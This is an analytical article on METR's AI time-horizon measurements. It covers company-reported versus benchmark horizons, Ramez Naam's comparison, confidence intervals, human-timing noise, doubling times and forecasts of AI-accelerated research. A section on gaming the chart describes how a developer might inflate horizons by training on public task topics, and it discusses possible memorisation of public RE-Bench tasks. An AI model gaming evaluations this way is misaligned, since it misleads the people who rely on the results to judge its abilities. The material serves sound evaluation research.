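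### Horizons that do not come from METR

Other people also publish time horizons, and they arrive at them in very different ways.

Some time horizon figures come from applying METR's method to another benchmark. Examples include Lyptus's cybersecurity horizons and those from WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems. In early 2026, horizons on WeirdML were almost four times as long as METR's, though they were doubling at a similar rate. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's suite might have had a horizon of nearly 20 hours on WeirdML. Both measurements would be valid, but a reader who saw only "20 hours" and remembered METR's chart would think the model had jumped two doublings ahead.

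Some analysts infer a model's horizon without giving it any of METR's tasks. They usually start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 has a METR horizon of four hours, and one with an ECI of 155 has a horizon of eight. If the horizon doubles with every five points, a new model at 165 would get an estimated horizon of 32 hours, even though nobody has tested it on tasks that long.

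The inference works only if the index and the horizon keep rising together. One attempt in February 2026 relied on eight models that METR had measured. Adding the benchmark scores of one new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed the results substantially, moving GPT-5.3-Codex from behind Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead of it.

The ECI also covers more than software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software benchmarks alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Inferring time horizons from the overall index would give Astra the longer one, although METR's suites consist mainly of software tasks, where Fable leads. At five points per doubling, using Astra's overall score instead of its software score would lengthen its inferred horizon by about a third.

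The time horizons in a scenario such as AI 2027 are forecasts, so they are not evidence of what AI can do. Readers can test them against later METR measurements.

Companies have also begun to estimate horizons from the tasks their own staff give to agents. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than those in any test suite, but they differ between companies and change from month to month because employees decide what to delegate.

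### Ramez Naam's comparison

The author and investor Ramez Naam compared three of these kinds of figure in a post of 21 November 2026, the day after METR published TH2. Naam argued that METR's chart and the forecasts that build on it are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now. All the figures are at 80% success:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on the company's own work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
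| Ratio of the 26.7-hour horizon inferred for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Ratio of the horizon inferred for the same models the companies used | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio of the horizon in the AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

The arithmetic is right. Dividing 1,602 minutes (26.7 hours) by 133 and 177 gives about 12 and 9 minutes. But Naam inferred the 26.7-hour horizon from the ECI, and METR never measured it. The figure is for the strongest model available on that date, which may not be the one that OpenAI's or Google's staff were using.

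The model-matched ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer and about a quarter of the size. Part of the difference for OpenAI comes from an adjustment to the company's figure, which Faisal gives as 16 minutes. With that figure, the ratio of 33 implies an inferred horizon of nearly nine hours, well short of 26.7 hours.

METR's own result for GPT-6 Astra, a model that has itself topped the ECI, provides another check on the inferred 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% would mean 107 to 160 hours at 50%, or about three to four working weeks. METR measured about one working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that is a 50% horizon, the inferred figure is probably about three times too long, even as a prediction of METR's own results.

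The gap is still large without the inference. One working week at a 50% success rate corresponds to between 7 and 10 hours at 80%, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The headline ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap, but Naam's broader point holds.

### What the companies reported

OpenAI's report of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents still do badly. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI found that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

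If the 46% figure describes the same agents and the same sort of work as the 12-minute figure, OpenAI's 50% horizon is a little over two hours. METR's 50% horizon of a working week would then be a little under 20 times as long, compared with 33 to 50 times at 80%. So the gap depends a good deal on the success rate, and Naam chose 80%, which makes it look larger.

OpenAI's agents have a much flatter success curve on staff work than agents have on METR's tasks. If their curve were as steep as is usual on METR's tasks, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a 50% horizon of about an hour and would complete only about 28% of tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI's agents did much better than that on long tasks, relative to how they did on short ones. The success rates for training-run checks and inference code suggest why. At a company, the kind of task may predict success better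 than its length does, and a few kinds that agents handle badly will pull down the 80% horizon however well agents do on the others.

The 12-minute figure is compatible with OpenAI's claim in September that its automated research intern could do some tasks that take a researcher a few days. An agent can complete some three-day tasks and still fail one in five 12-minute tasks, especially if people give it less explanation for the short ones.

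Naam's nine-minute figure comes from Google's safety report for its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The figure is consistent with the report's overall finding that Google sees no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. Agents are automating some components, but people remain involved. This would be surprising if Google's agents could reliably do a day of its researchers' work.

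The difference between 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google does not show that OpenAI's agents are better, because the two companies' employees delegate different tasks and may estimate human time differently. A single company's tasks can also change over time. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so its June and October figures, which Naam uses to argue that real-world progress is slow, cover different mixes of work.

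### Three objections to Naam's argument

An addendum to Naam's post replies to three objections, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Lee's breakdown shows that it isn't, and the comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests that the ECI overstates METR horizons. Correcting for this shrinks the ratio of 133 but does not remove the gap, because METR's measured horizon is also dozens of times as long as OpenAI's at 80%.

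Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, its models could have set the frontier on 1 September, and we could learn little about them from the other companies' data. Matching the models mostly answers this objection, because the ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's figure with the horizon inferred for the models that figure describes. But we still can't tell from these ratios how well Anthropic's agents do on Anthropic's own work. Naam's post uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, which Naam calls irresponsible.

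An outside evaluation hasn't filled that gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

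Employees sometimes ask for things that no agent could do, for example because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, whereas METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suites. Suppose that 15% of a company's requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as is usual in METR's data, its 80% horizon drops to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and its 50% horizon to about two thirds. If 20% of requests are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon.

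This doesn't make the company figures wrong, since a manager cares about the requests employees really make, including bad ones. But some of the gap may reflect the requests rather than the agents, because a person would fail on some of the same requests too.

Differences in whose working time is counted may explain another large part of the gap. METR times newcomers, while a company is more likely to estimate how long its own staff would take, because it rarely pays a person to redo work that an agent has finished. If OpenAI's staff are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as the maintainers in METR's test were, a ratio of 33 falls to between about 2 and 7. This range is rough because that test was small.

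Naam's evidence shows that benchmark horizons do not carry over to a company's own work, but the gap is not evidence that METR, OpenAI or Google measured their own tasks badly. Naam does not blame the people who build benchmarks, and credits METR with working to close the gap.

Naam's title, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is therefore too strong. An accurate version would be "At 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see on their own work."

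### A test for comparing two figures

Before comparing two horizons, a reader can check four things:

1. Did somebody measure both, on actual tasks? An inferred horizon or a point on a scenario's curve is a prediction, so a comparison with a measurement tests the prediction.
2. Do both come from the same suite, in the same version? For METR this means TH1.0, TH1.1 or TH2, and for TH1.1 also whether the figure dates from before or after 3 March 2026.
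3. Do both use the same success rate?
4. Did the evaluators time people, limit the agents and treat cheating in the same way? This is usually safe to assume for two models that one organisation measured together.

When two figures come from different suites, models measured on both can help estimate how they compare. METR's January list has no TH1.1 figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 2 minutes on TH1.0. GPT-5's horizon grew by 55% between the two suites and Opus 4.5's by 11%, so Sonnet 4.5's TH1.1 horizon would probably have been between 2 hours 15 minutes and 3 hours 9 minutes. This estimate puts Sonnet 4.5 well behind Opus 4.5, but it is too rough to rank Sonnet 4.5 with much confidence against o3, which had a TH1.1 horizon of 2 hours 1 minute.

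GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week comes from TH2 and Opus 4.6's 12 hours comes from TH1.1, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. To say how much longer Astra's horizon is, a reader would need a TH2 result for Opus 4.6 or for another model with a reliable figure on TH1.1.

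## How precise a single figure is

Even within one suite, a horizon is less precise than a figure in hours and minutes suggests. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The headline about "five hours of expert level autonomy" left out the interval. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the organisation intends its error bars to be taken seriously, and admitted having no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

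METR's suite had too few long tasks to rule out a horizon of 20 hours for Opus 4.5, although METR's staff would have been surprised to find one that long. The range is also wide because METR reports a 95% interval. A commenter under the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* pointed out that METR could instead publish a narrower interval with about 70% confidence. For Opus 4.5, this would run from roughly three to ten hours, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. "About five hours, and probably between three and ten" is a fair way to report the result.

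### How METR calculates the interval

Any suite is a sample of the tasks METR could have written, and a different sample would have produced a different horizon. METR can't write a hundred suites to see how much the result varies, so it simulates them by resampling the tasks it has, a technique called bootstrapping.

TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families. To build each simulated suite, a computer picks a family at random from the full list 79 times, so some families come up more than once and others never do. It then draws tasks within each family, and runs of each task, in the same way, and fits a new curve to the result. After many repeats, METR discards the shortest 2.5% and longest 2.5% of the horizons and publishes the remaining range as a 95% confidence interval. Kwa estimates that reproducing METR's analysis takes roughly 300,000 curve fits, mostly for these intervals.

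On average, a simulated suite lacks about 37% of the task families. If a model's horizon depends heavily on a few families of hard tasks, the horizon drops whenever those families are missing, so the interval is wide.

The precision of a horizon figure therefore depends heavily on the number of tasks near the model's horizon. TH1.0 had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Suppose an agent succeeds on seven of 14 two-hour tasks. Its true success rate on work of that length could be from about 24% to 76%. At a steepness of 1, a 24% success rate on two-hour tasks gives a horizon of 38 minutes, and 76% gives 6 hours 20 minutes. The suite's shorter and longer tasks narrow this range because they also help determine the curve.

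### Why the interval widens as models improve

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. It has plenty of both for an agent with a 30-minute horizon. But the strongest models saturate the task suite, meaning that it has few tasks longer than their horizons, and TH1.1 has none longer than 30 hours.

Suppose an agent's horizon depended entirely on ten 16-hour tasks, again with a steepness of 1. A sixth success would raise the horizon from 16 hours to 24, and a ninth would raise it from 64 hours to 144.

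The effect appears in METR's real data for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon is about 12 hours. Cotra gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally and says that different levels of ability are very hard to tell apart in this range.

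Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise for a while. In its announcement of TH1.1, METR (2026) reported that the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times the estimate on the new one. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. New long tasks take a lot of work to add because people have to be timed on them. According to a reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the incomplete set of human times in HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect, and the difficulty of collecting them probably grows exponentially with task length.

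### A horizon of 1,044.78 minutes

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*. In May, METR added a notice to its measurements page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

A leaderboard site nevertheless lists the model at 1,044.78 minutes, or about 17 hours 25 minutes. The second decimal place represents differences of less than a second of human work, while the interval is more than 46 hours wide. The figure is probably the unrounded output of the curve fit. An accurate entry would be "at least 16 hours."

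Ranking the models by the upper ends of their intervals would be just as misleading, because it would put the older model, Opus 4.6 (66 hours), ahead of Mythos Preview (55 hours).

### Errors outside the interval

METR varies the tasks and runs in its simulated suites but keeps the human completion times and the type of curve fixed, so the published interval does not account for errors in either.

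Alexander Barry examined these errors in a March 2026 modelling note for METR, published shortly after the organisation corrected its regularization mistake. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and the interval includes it. The others are smaller, but most of the alternatives Barry tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because it was closest to the end of the suite:

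| Analysis of the same Opus 4.6 runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| One curve steepness shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these fall inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, the last one only just.

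METR's formula predicts that strong models almost never fail very easy tasks. At a curve steepness of 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts. Real models fail more often than that, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so it produces a flatter curve. At a steepness of 0.7, the predicted failure rate is about one in 100.

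A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon, as METR's regularization mistake showed. A few careless errors on trivial tasks can flatten the curve and so make the model look better.

As a test, Barry changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the record strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

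Barry then tried about a dozen other reasonable ways to fit the success rates. For recent models, these lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Barry also left out one task family at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on it. The version with a single shared steepness predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian, in a statistical paper of October 2026, also found that this version did better than METR's original method. Several other curves did almost as well in Barry's test, so it is evidence for 8 hours 20 minutes over 11 hours 59 minutes, but not conclusive evidence.

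The 80% horizon is even less certain. Barry's figures imply about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. An independent reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, goes much further than Barry, arguing that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

A few tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. In TH1.1, 34 of the 228 tasks have public instructions and solutions. Removing these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 failed every run of one of them, and Opus 4.6 passed every run. On three others, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% with Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% with Opus 4.6.

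Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve improving a score as far as possible. Barry concludes that the scores are probably genuine, and that a few tasks can change a time horizon estimate by hours.

Barry estimates that 80% of individual human baseliners' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR relies on such estimates for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 and for 26 of the 31 longest.

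Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. The suite has more 10-hour tasks than 40-hour tasks, so a task that METR lists at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task whose time was overestimated than a longer one whose time was underestimated. A model that solves it still gets credit for 20 hours.

Nobody can remove the noise in the human times directly, because the true task lengths are unknown. Barry added extra noise to those times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is so uncertain that Barry cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60% for the strongest models. A cruder check, which treats every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

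ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis carried the uncertainty about how long each task takes humans through to the horizons, and the intervals widened by only 14%. METR's overestimates for some tasks largely cancel its underestimates for others across a suite, but an error in the same direction on every task does not cancel and could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler's other main result is that horizons are 28 to 47% longer if failed human attempts count, whereas Barry's noise correction shortens them. Applying both to Opus 4.6 would give a horizon of roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to the published 12. The corrections may not combine so neatly, but a critic who applies only those that shorten a horizon, or only those that lengthen it, will get a misleading result.

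TH2's human times probably have the same problem, because most of them are estimates. If they are as noisy as those in TH1.1, a task that METR lists at 40 hours could easily take people anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. GPT-6 Astra's figure is no more precise than "about a working week".

### Could a developer game the chart?

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* appeared in December 2025, just after METR published its figure for Opus 4.5. It argues that people were basing investment decisions and forecasts on the 14 tasks of one to four hours, and that getting one or two more of them right would substantially lengthen a model's horizon.

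The post's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, which would suggest a longer horizon. But it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. There were only six of those tasks, mostly hacking contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had held back from training the model in hacking because the skill is dangerous. If so, the 59 minutes partly reflected a safety policy.

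Every HCAST task has a published description, so a developer could also collect training material on the same topics. The author does not accuse any company of doing this to look better on METR's chart. Companies have commercial reasons to train models in programming and machine learning, and training for those reasons would have the same effect on the horizon.

A commenter said that the chart magnifies small differences. On the suite as a whole, o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. On a suite of 170 tasks, five percentage points amount to eight or nine tasks. Small differences in score become large differences in horizon because the scale counts each doubling of human time as one step. This doesn't make the horizons wrong, but a few lucky or unlucky tasks can look like a large difference in ability.

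METR's staff accepted much of this. A co-author of the original paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of a list of ways people overrate or misread horizons. Kwa answered that the slope of the long-run trend always mattered more than any one model's horizon. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, for instance, hardly affects the slope. That is a good defence of the trend, but Kwa thereby concedes the post's point about individual figures, which most news reports are about.

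### Which differences between models are worth reporting

When METR runs two models on the same tasks, their horizon estimates share some errors. If the baseliners took twice as long as typical engineers, both horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the ratio between them would still be right. An unusually easy set of two-hour tasks would also raise both horizons, though perhaps not equally. Other errors affect only one model's horizon, as Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench show.

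Kwa says that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single figures. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two, the ratio between two horizons is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 when their errors are unrelated, and about 1.6 when the errors have a correlation of 0.75. A twofold gap is therefore a reasonable threshold for saying that one model is ahead. Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR's January 2026 software change alone moved o3's horizon by 17%.

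These limits give a rough rule for two 50% horizons from the same suite:

| Gap | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25% | "about the same" | Grok 4 (1 hour 50 minutes) and o3 (1 hour 34 minutes) on TH1.0 |
| 25% to twofold | "probably longer", with both intervals | Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes) and GPT-5 (3 hours 34 minutes) on TH1.1 |
| Twofold or more | "longer" | Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes) and o3 (2 hours 1 minute) on TH1.1 |
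| Any, if one horizon is above 16 hours on TH1.1 | "at least 16 hours", with no ratio | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 |

Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal. METR simulates its suites separately for each model, so the published intervals include errors the models share. For a firmer answer, an analyst can use METR's public data to compare both models on the same simulated suites and count how often each has the longer time horizon.

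## Reading doubling times and using them in forecasts

METR found that the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Many news reports about METR's chart give only the pace of improvement and leave out individual models. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a republished Sky News article, describes METR's finding more broadly, as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

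### What doubles

The doubling time is how long it takes for the best agents' time horizon to double. That horizon is the time humans need for software tasks that the agents complete with a 50% success rate. An agent's ability, its usefulness and the share of work it can take over may grow at quite different rates.

A time horizon can double while the score on the task suite rises only slightly, as with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, because under METR's formula a doubling raises the success rate by a limited amount at any task length. If an agent with a steepness of 1 improves from a two-hour horizon to a four-hour one, its success rate rises from 50% to 67% on two-hour tasks and from 20% to 33% on eight-hour tasks. The increase is at most 17 percentage points at any task length.

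How much a doubling helps therefore depends on the work. A team whose tasks mostly take half an hour would see this agent's success rate rise from 80% to 89%, which is a useful gain but far from twice as good. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation.

The Sky News article also explains an exponential trend as "a doubling in growth". A steady doubling time means the growth rate stays the same. If the growth rate doubled, the doubling time would halve.

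Newsroom America correctly identifies the length of tasks models can complete as the quantity that has doubled, but it gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, which is the rate for recent years only. A correct sentence would be: "Since 2019, the length of software tasks that the best AI agents complete half the time, measured in human working time, has doubled about every seven months, and recently faster."

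### Seven months, four months or 3.6

In August 2025, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR's original report had already mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months from 2024, but only six data points supported it, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The post reports that the January 2026 suite made the recent trend look faster still, at about tenfold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

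To convert a doubling time of *d* months into growth over a year, calculate 2^(12/*d*):

| Doubling time | Period | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| about 7 months (210 days) | 2019 to 2025 | 3.3 times |
| about 6 months (185 days) | 2024 | 3.9 times |
| about 4.4 months (135 days) | January to August 2025 | 6.5 times |
| about 4 months | recent years, as news reports give it | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 10 times |

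Small differences in the doubling time soon lead to large differences in the forecast horizon. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, a four-month one by 64 and a 3.6-month one by about 100.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of suite. Between the GPT-4 version of November 2023 and Opus 4.5, released two years later, the horizon grew 34-fold on TH1.0 (from 8.5 minutes to 289) and 89-fold on TH1.1 (from 3.6 minutes to 320). It therefore doubled every 4.7 months on the old tasks and every 3.7 months on the new ones. This calculation is rough because it uses only two models, but it shows why a doubling time should be reported with its suite as well as its dates. METR warns that it cannot compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period, because it did not remeasure the models from before 2023.

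Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds acceleration on three metrics, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. A four-month doubling time is therefore a poor basis for forecasting AI progress in management or nursing.

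### How errors in the measurements affect the rate

The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of the human times in several ways, the doubling time moved by less than 10% each time, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. A drop in the doubling time from four months to 3.6 is also a 10% difference, so a headline announcing that progress had sped up would overstate the change.

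An error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If all of METR's human times were 2.3 times too long, every horizon would also be 2.3 times too long. The corrected trend would reach any given length later, by about five months if the doubling time is four months and a little over eight months if it is seven.

Errors that grow with task length do change the rate, and they can affect the recent acceleration more than the long-run trend. Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, warned that most of the longer tasks have no human timing, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. If the human times near Opus 4.5's horizon are twice as long as they should be and those near GPT-4's are right, the horizon has grown 44-fold since GPT-4 on TH1.1, and the doubling time is 4.4 months instead of 3.7. ErnestScribbler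 could not test a related possibility, that METR's harder tasks went to stronger baseliners, and has asked METR for the data.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Tenfold steps look the same size on METR's chart, but the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours because of the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The study uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the questions are METR's tasks and the students are AI systems.

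A system whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has improved only slightly on tasks of any length, much less than the jump on the chart suggests. The flat stretch matters most for six systems, mainly of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of them, Fithian's revised horizon falls outside METR's confidence interval. People often measure the recent acceleration from these models.

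Beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers, difficulty could also rise slowly with task length in some ranges and quickly in others. If two-week tasks are hardly harder for an agent than one-week tasks, a small improvement in agents will raise the horizon sharply. If they are much harder, the horizon will stall while agents keep improving. Neither effect would show up in the doubling time until METR had enough tasks of those lengths. Fithian recommends plotting difficulty against human time to look for such ranges.

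The paper does not challenge the exponential growth itself, and one of its results supports METR's figures. Fithian plotted the systems' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, and after rescaling, these nearly matched METR's published figures on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR fits one straight line to tasks of all lengths, so the flat stretch has little effect on its results. METR's numbers are therefore a good guide to models' relative abilities, even where they are unreliable as literal counts of human minutes.

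### Does AI capability have a scale at all?

A more general objection is that nobody has a unit of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model "a big leap" requires a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

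Lewis gives the example of the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on METR's chart, where the horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, this one release, two and a half months after the last, would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling, much like many steps before it. The measurements alone don't show which scale is right.

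The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar weakness. Its scores appear to rise in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve upwards, but Lewis considers them essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Epoch AI changed the index's scale, so GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150. The spacing between scores also depends on the function Epoch AI assumes for converting benchmark results into ability.

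Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If both measures sped up in 2024, a change in the tests could have caused both speedups, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems. Kwa acknowledges a similar problem at METR, which mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two.

Fithian's result is a partial answer. The ability scale comes from which systems solved which tasks, and it lines up with the logarithm of METR's horizons, which favours the reading that Opus 4.6 was an ordinary step. But Fithian also has to assume a curve linking ability to success, and uses METR's tasks, so Lewis could raise the same complaint.

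A better reply is that many uses of the chart do not need a unit of capability. Human hours have a true zero, so "the horizon doubled" is meaningful whether or not capability doubled. A forecast that the horizon will pass 100 hours by a certain date can turn out right or wrong without anyone defining intelligence. Lewis accepts that measurements can show which model is better. The argument refutes "twice as good" and "the biggest leap ever", but does little to weaken a forecast stated in hours.

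### Checking a scenario at the wrong success rate

The easiest mistake to make with forecasts is to compare time horizons measured at different success rates. AI 2027's fastest curve, which is for 80% success, was at four hours in December 2025, when METR published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. Plotting that figure on the scenario's chart would make progress look slightly ahead of the scenario.

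METR's 80% horizons have ranged from about a quarter to a tenth of its 50% horizons. That puts Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 30 to 75 minutes, so the curve was roughly three to eight times too high. In August 2025, the commenter on tdko's post who compared GPT-5 with this curve doubted that any model that year would reach an 80% horizon of 200 minutes, eight times GPT-5's, and by this estimate the commenter was right.

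The same mistake is possible a year later. The ratios in Naam's comparison imply that the scenario's curve was at about 22 hours in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon looks well ahead of that, but if it is a 50% horizon, the 80% figure is about 7 to 10 hours, less than half of what the scenario projected. AI 2027 was too fast on this measure, though it did predict steep growth when horizons were under two hours.

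### A one-month horizon is not an employee

Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, or 167 working hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year), as a landmark. Kwa says a straight extrapolation of the long-run trend reaches it in 2030, but recent progress suggests an earlier date. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is 40 hours, about two doublings short of 167. Those doublings would take seven months at the November 2026 rate and 14 months at the old one, if the TH2 figures are comparable with the original trend.

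An agent that reaches a one-month 50% horizon on that date would still fail half of the month-long tasks in a test suite, so an employer could not rely on it to do an employee's job for a month. Its 80% horizon would be about 28 to 42 hours if the 50% horizon is four to six times as long, as it usually is, so it would fail about one in five tasks that take even a week. The employer would also have to check each month-long project for failure, and by the delegation rule, handing one over saves time only if checking it takes less than about 83 hours.

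These tasks are also self-contained, whereas an employee's month involves changing instructions and working with other people. An agent's usefulness doesn't suddenly jump at 167 hours. Agents work faster than people and cost less, so a company may find one worth using on week-long tasks long before it reaches 167 hours, and may still need people for month-long tasks after it does.

### Horizons and the speed of research

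According to Kwa, the longest time horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its first paper in March 2025. Someone who assumed that research speed rises in proportion to time horizon would conclude that AI researchers were working six times as fast by the end of the year.

Suppose an agent can take over 10 hours of coding from a researcher's 40-hour week, and instructing it and checking its work takes the researcher two hours. The week's work then takes 32 hours, a speed-up of 1.25. Suppose another agent with twice the horizon can take over 20 hours and needs four hours of supervision. The work then takes 24 hours, a speed-up of 1.67. Even if doubling the horizon doubled the share of work the agent could do, which Kwa doubts, the researcher would be only a third faster than with the first agent.

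METR has started to measure speed-up separately. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further).

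The participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Both groups had an AI model, so this ratio compares the two models and doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear score to improve, a kind of work that suited Opus 4.6 unusually well in METR's earlier tests. A different research task might give a larger or smaller ratio. Still, the experiment measures the speed-up that people try to infer from time horizons.

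A third kind of evidence concerns a whole company. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for this speedup, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

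Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this doubling implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Models improve through more training compute and better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods. For models to improve twice as fast, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and computing power does not speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

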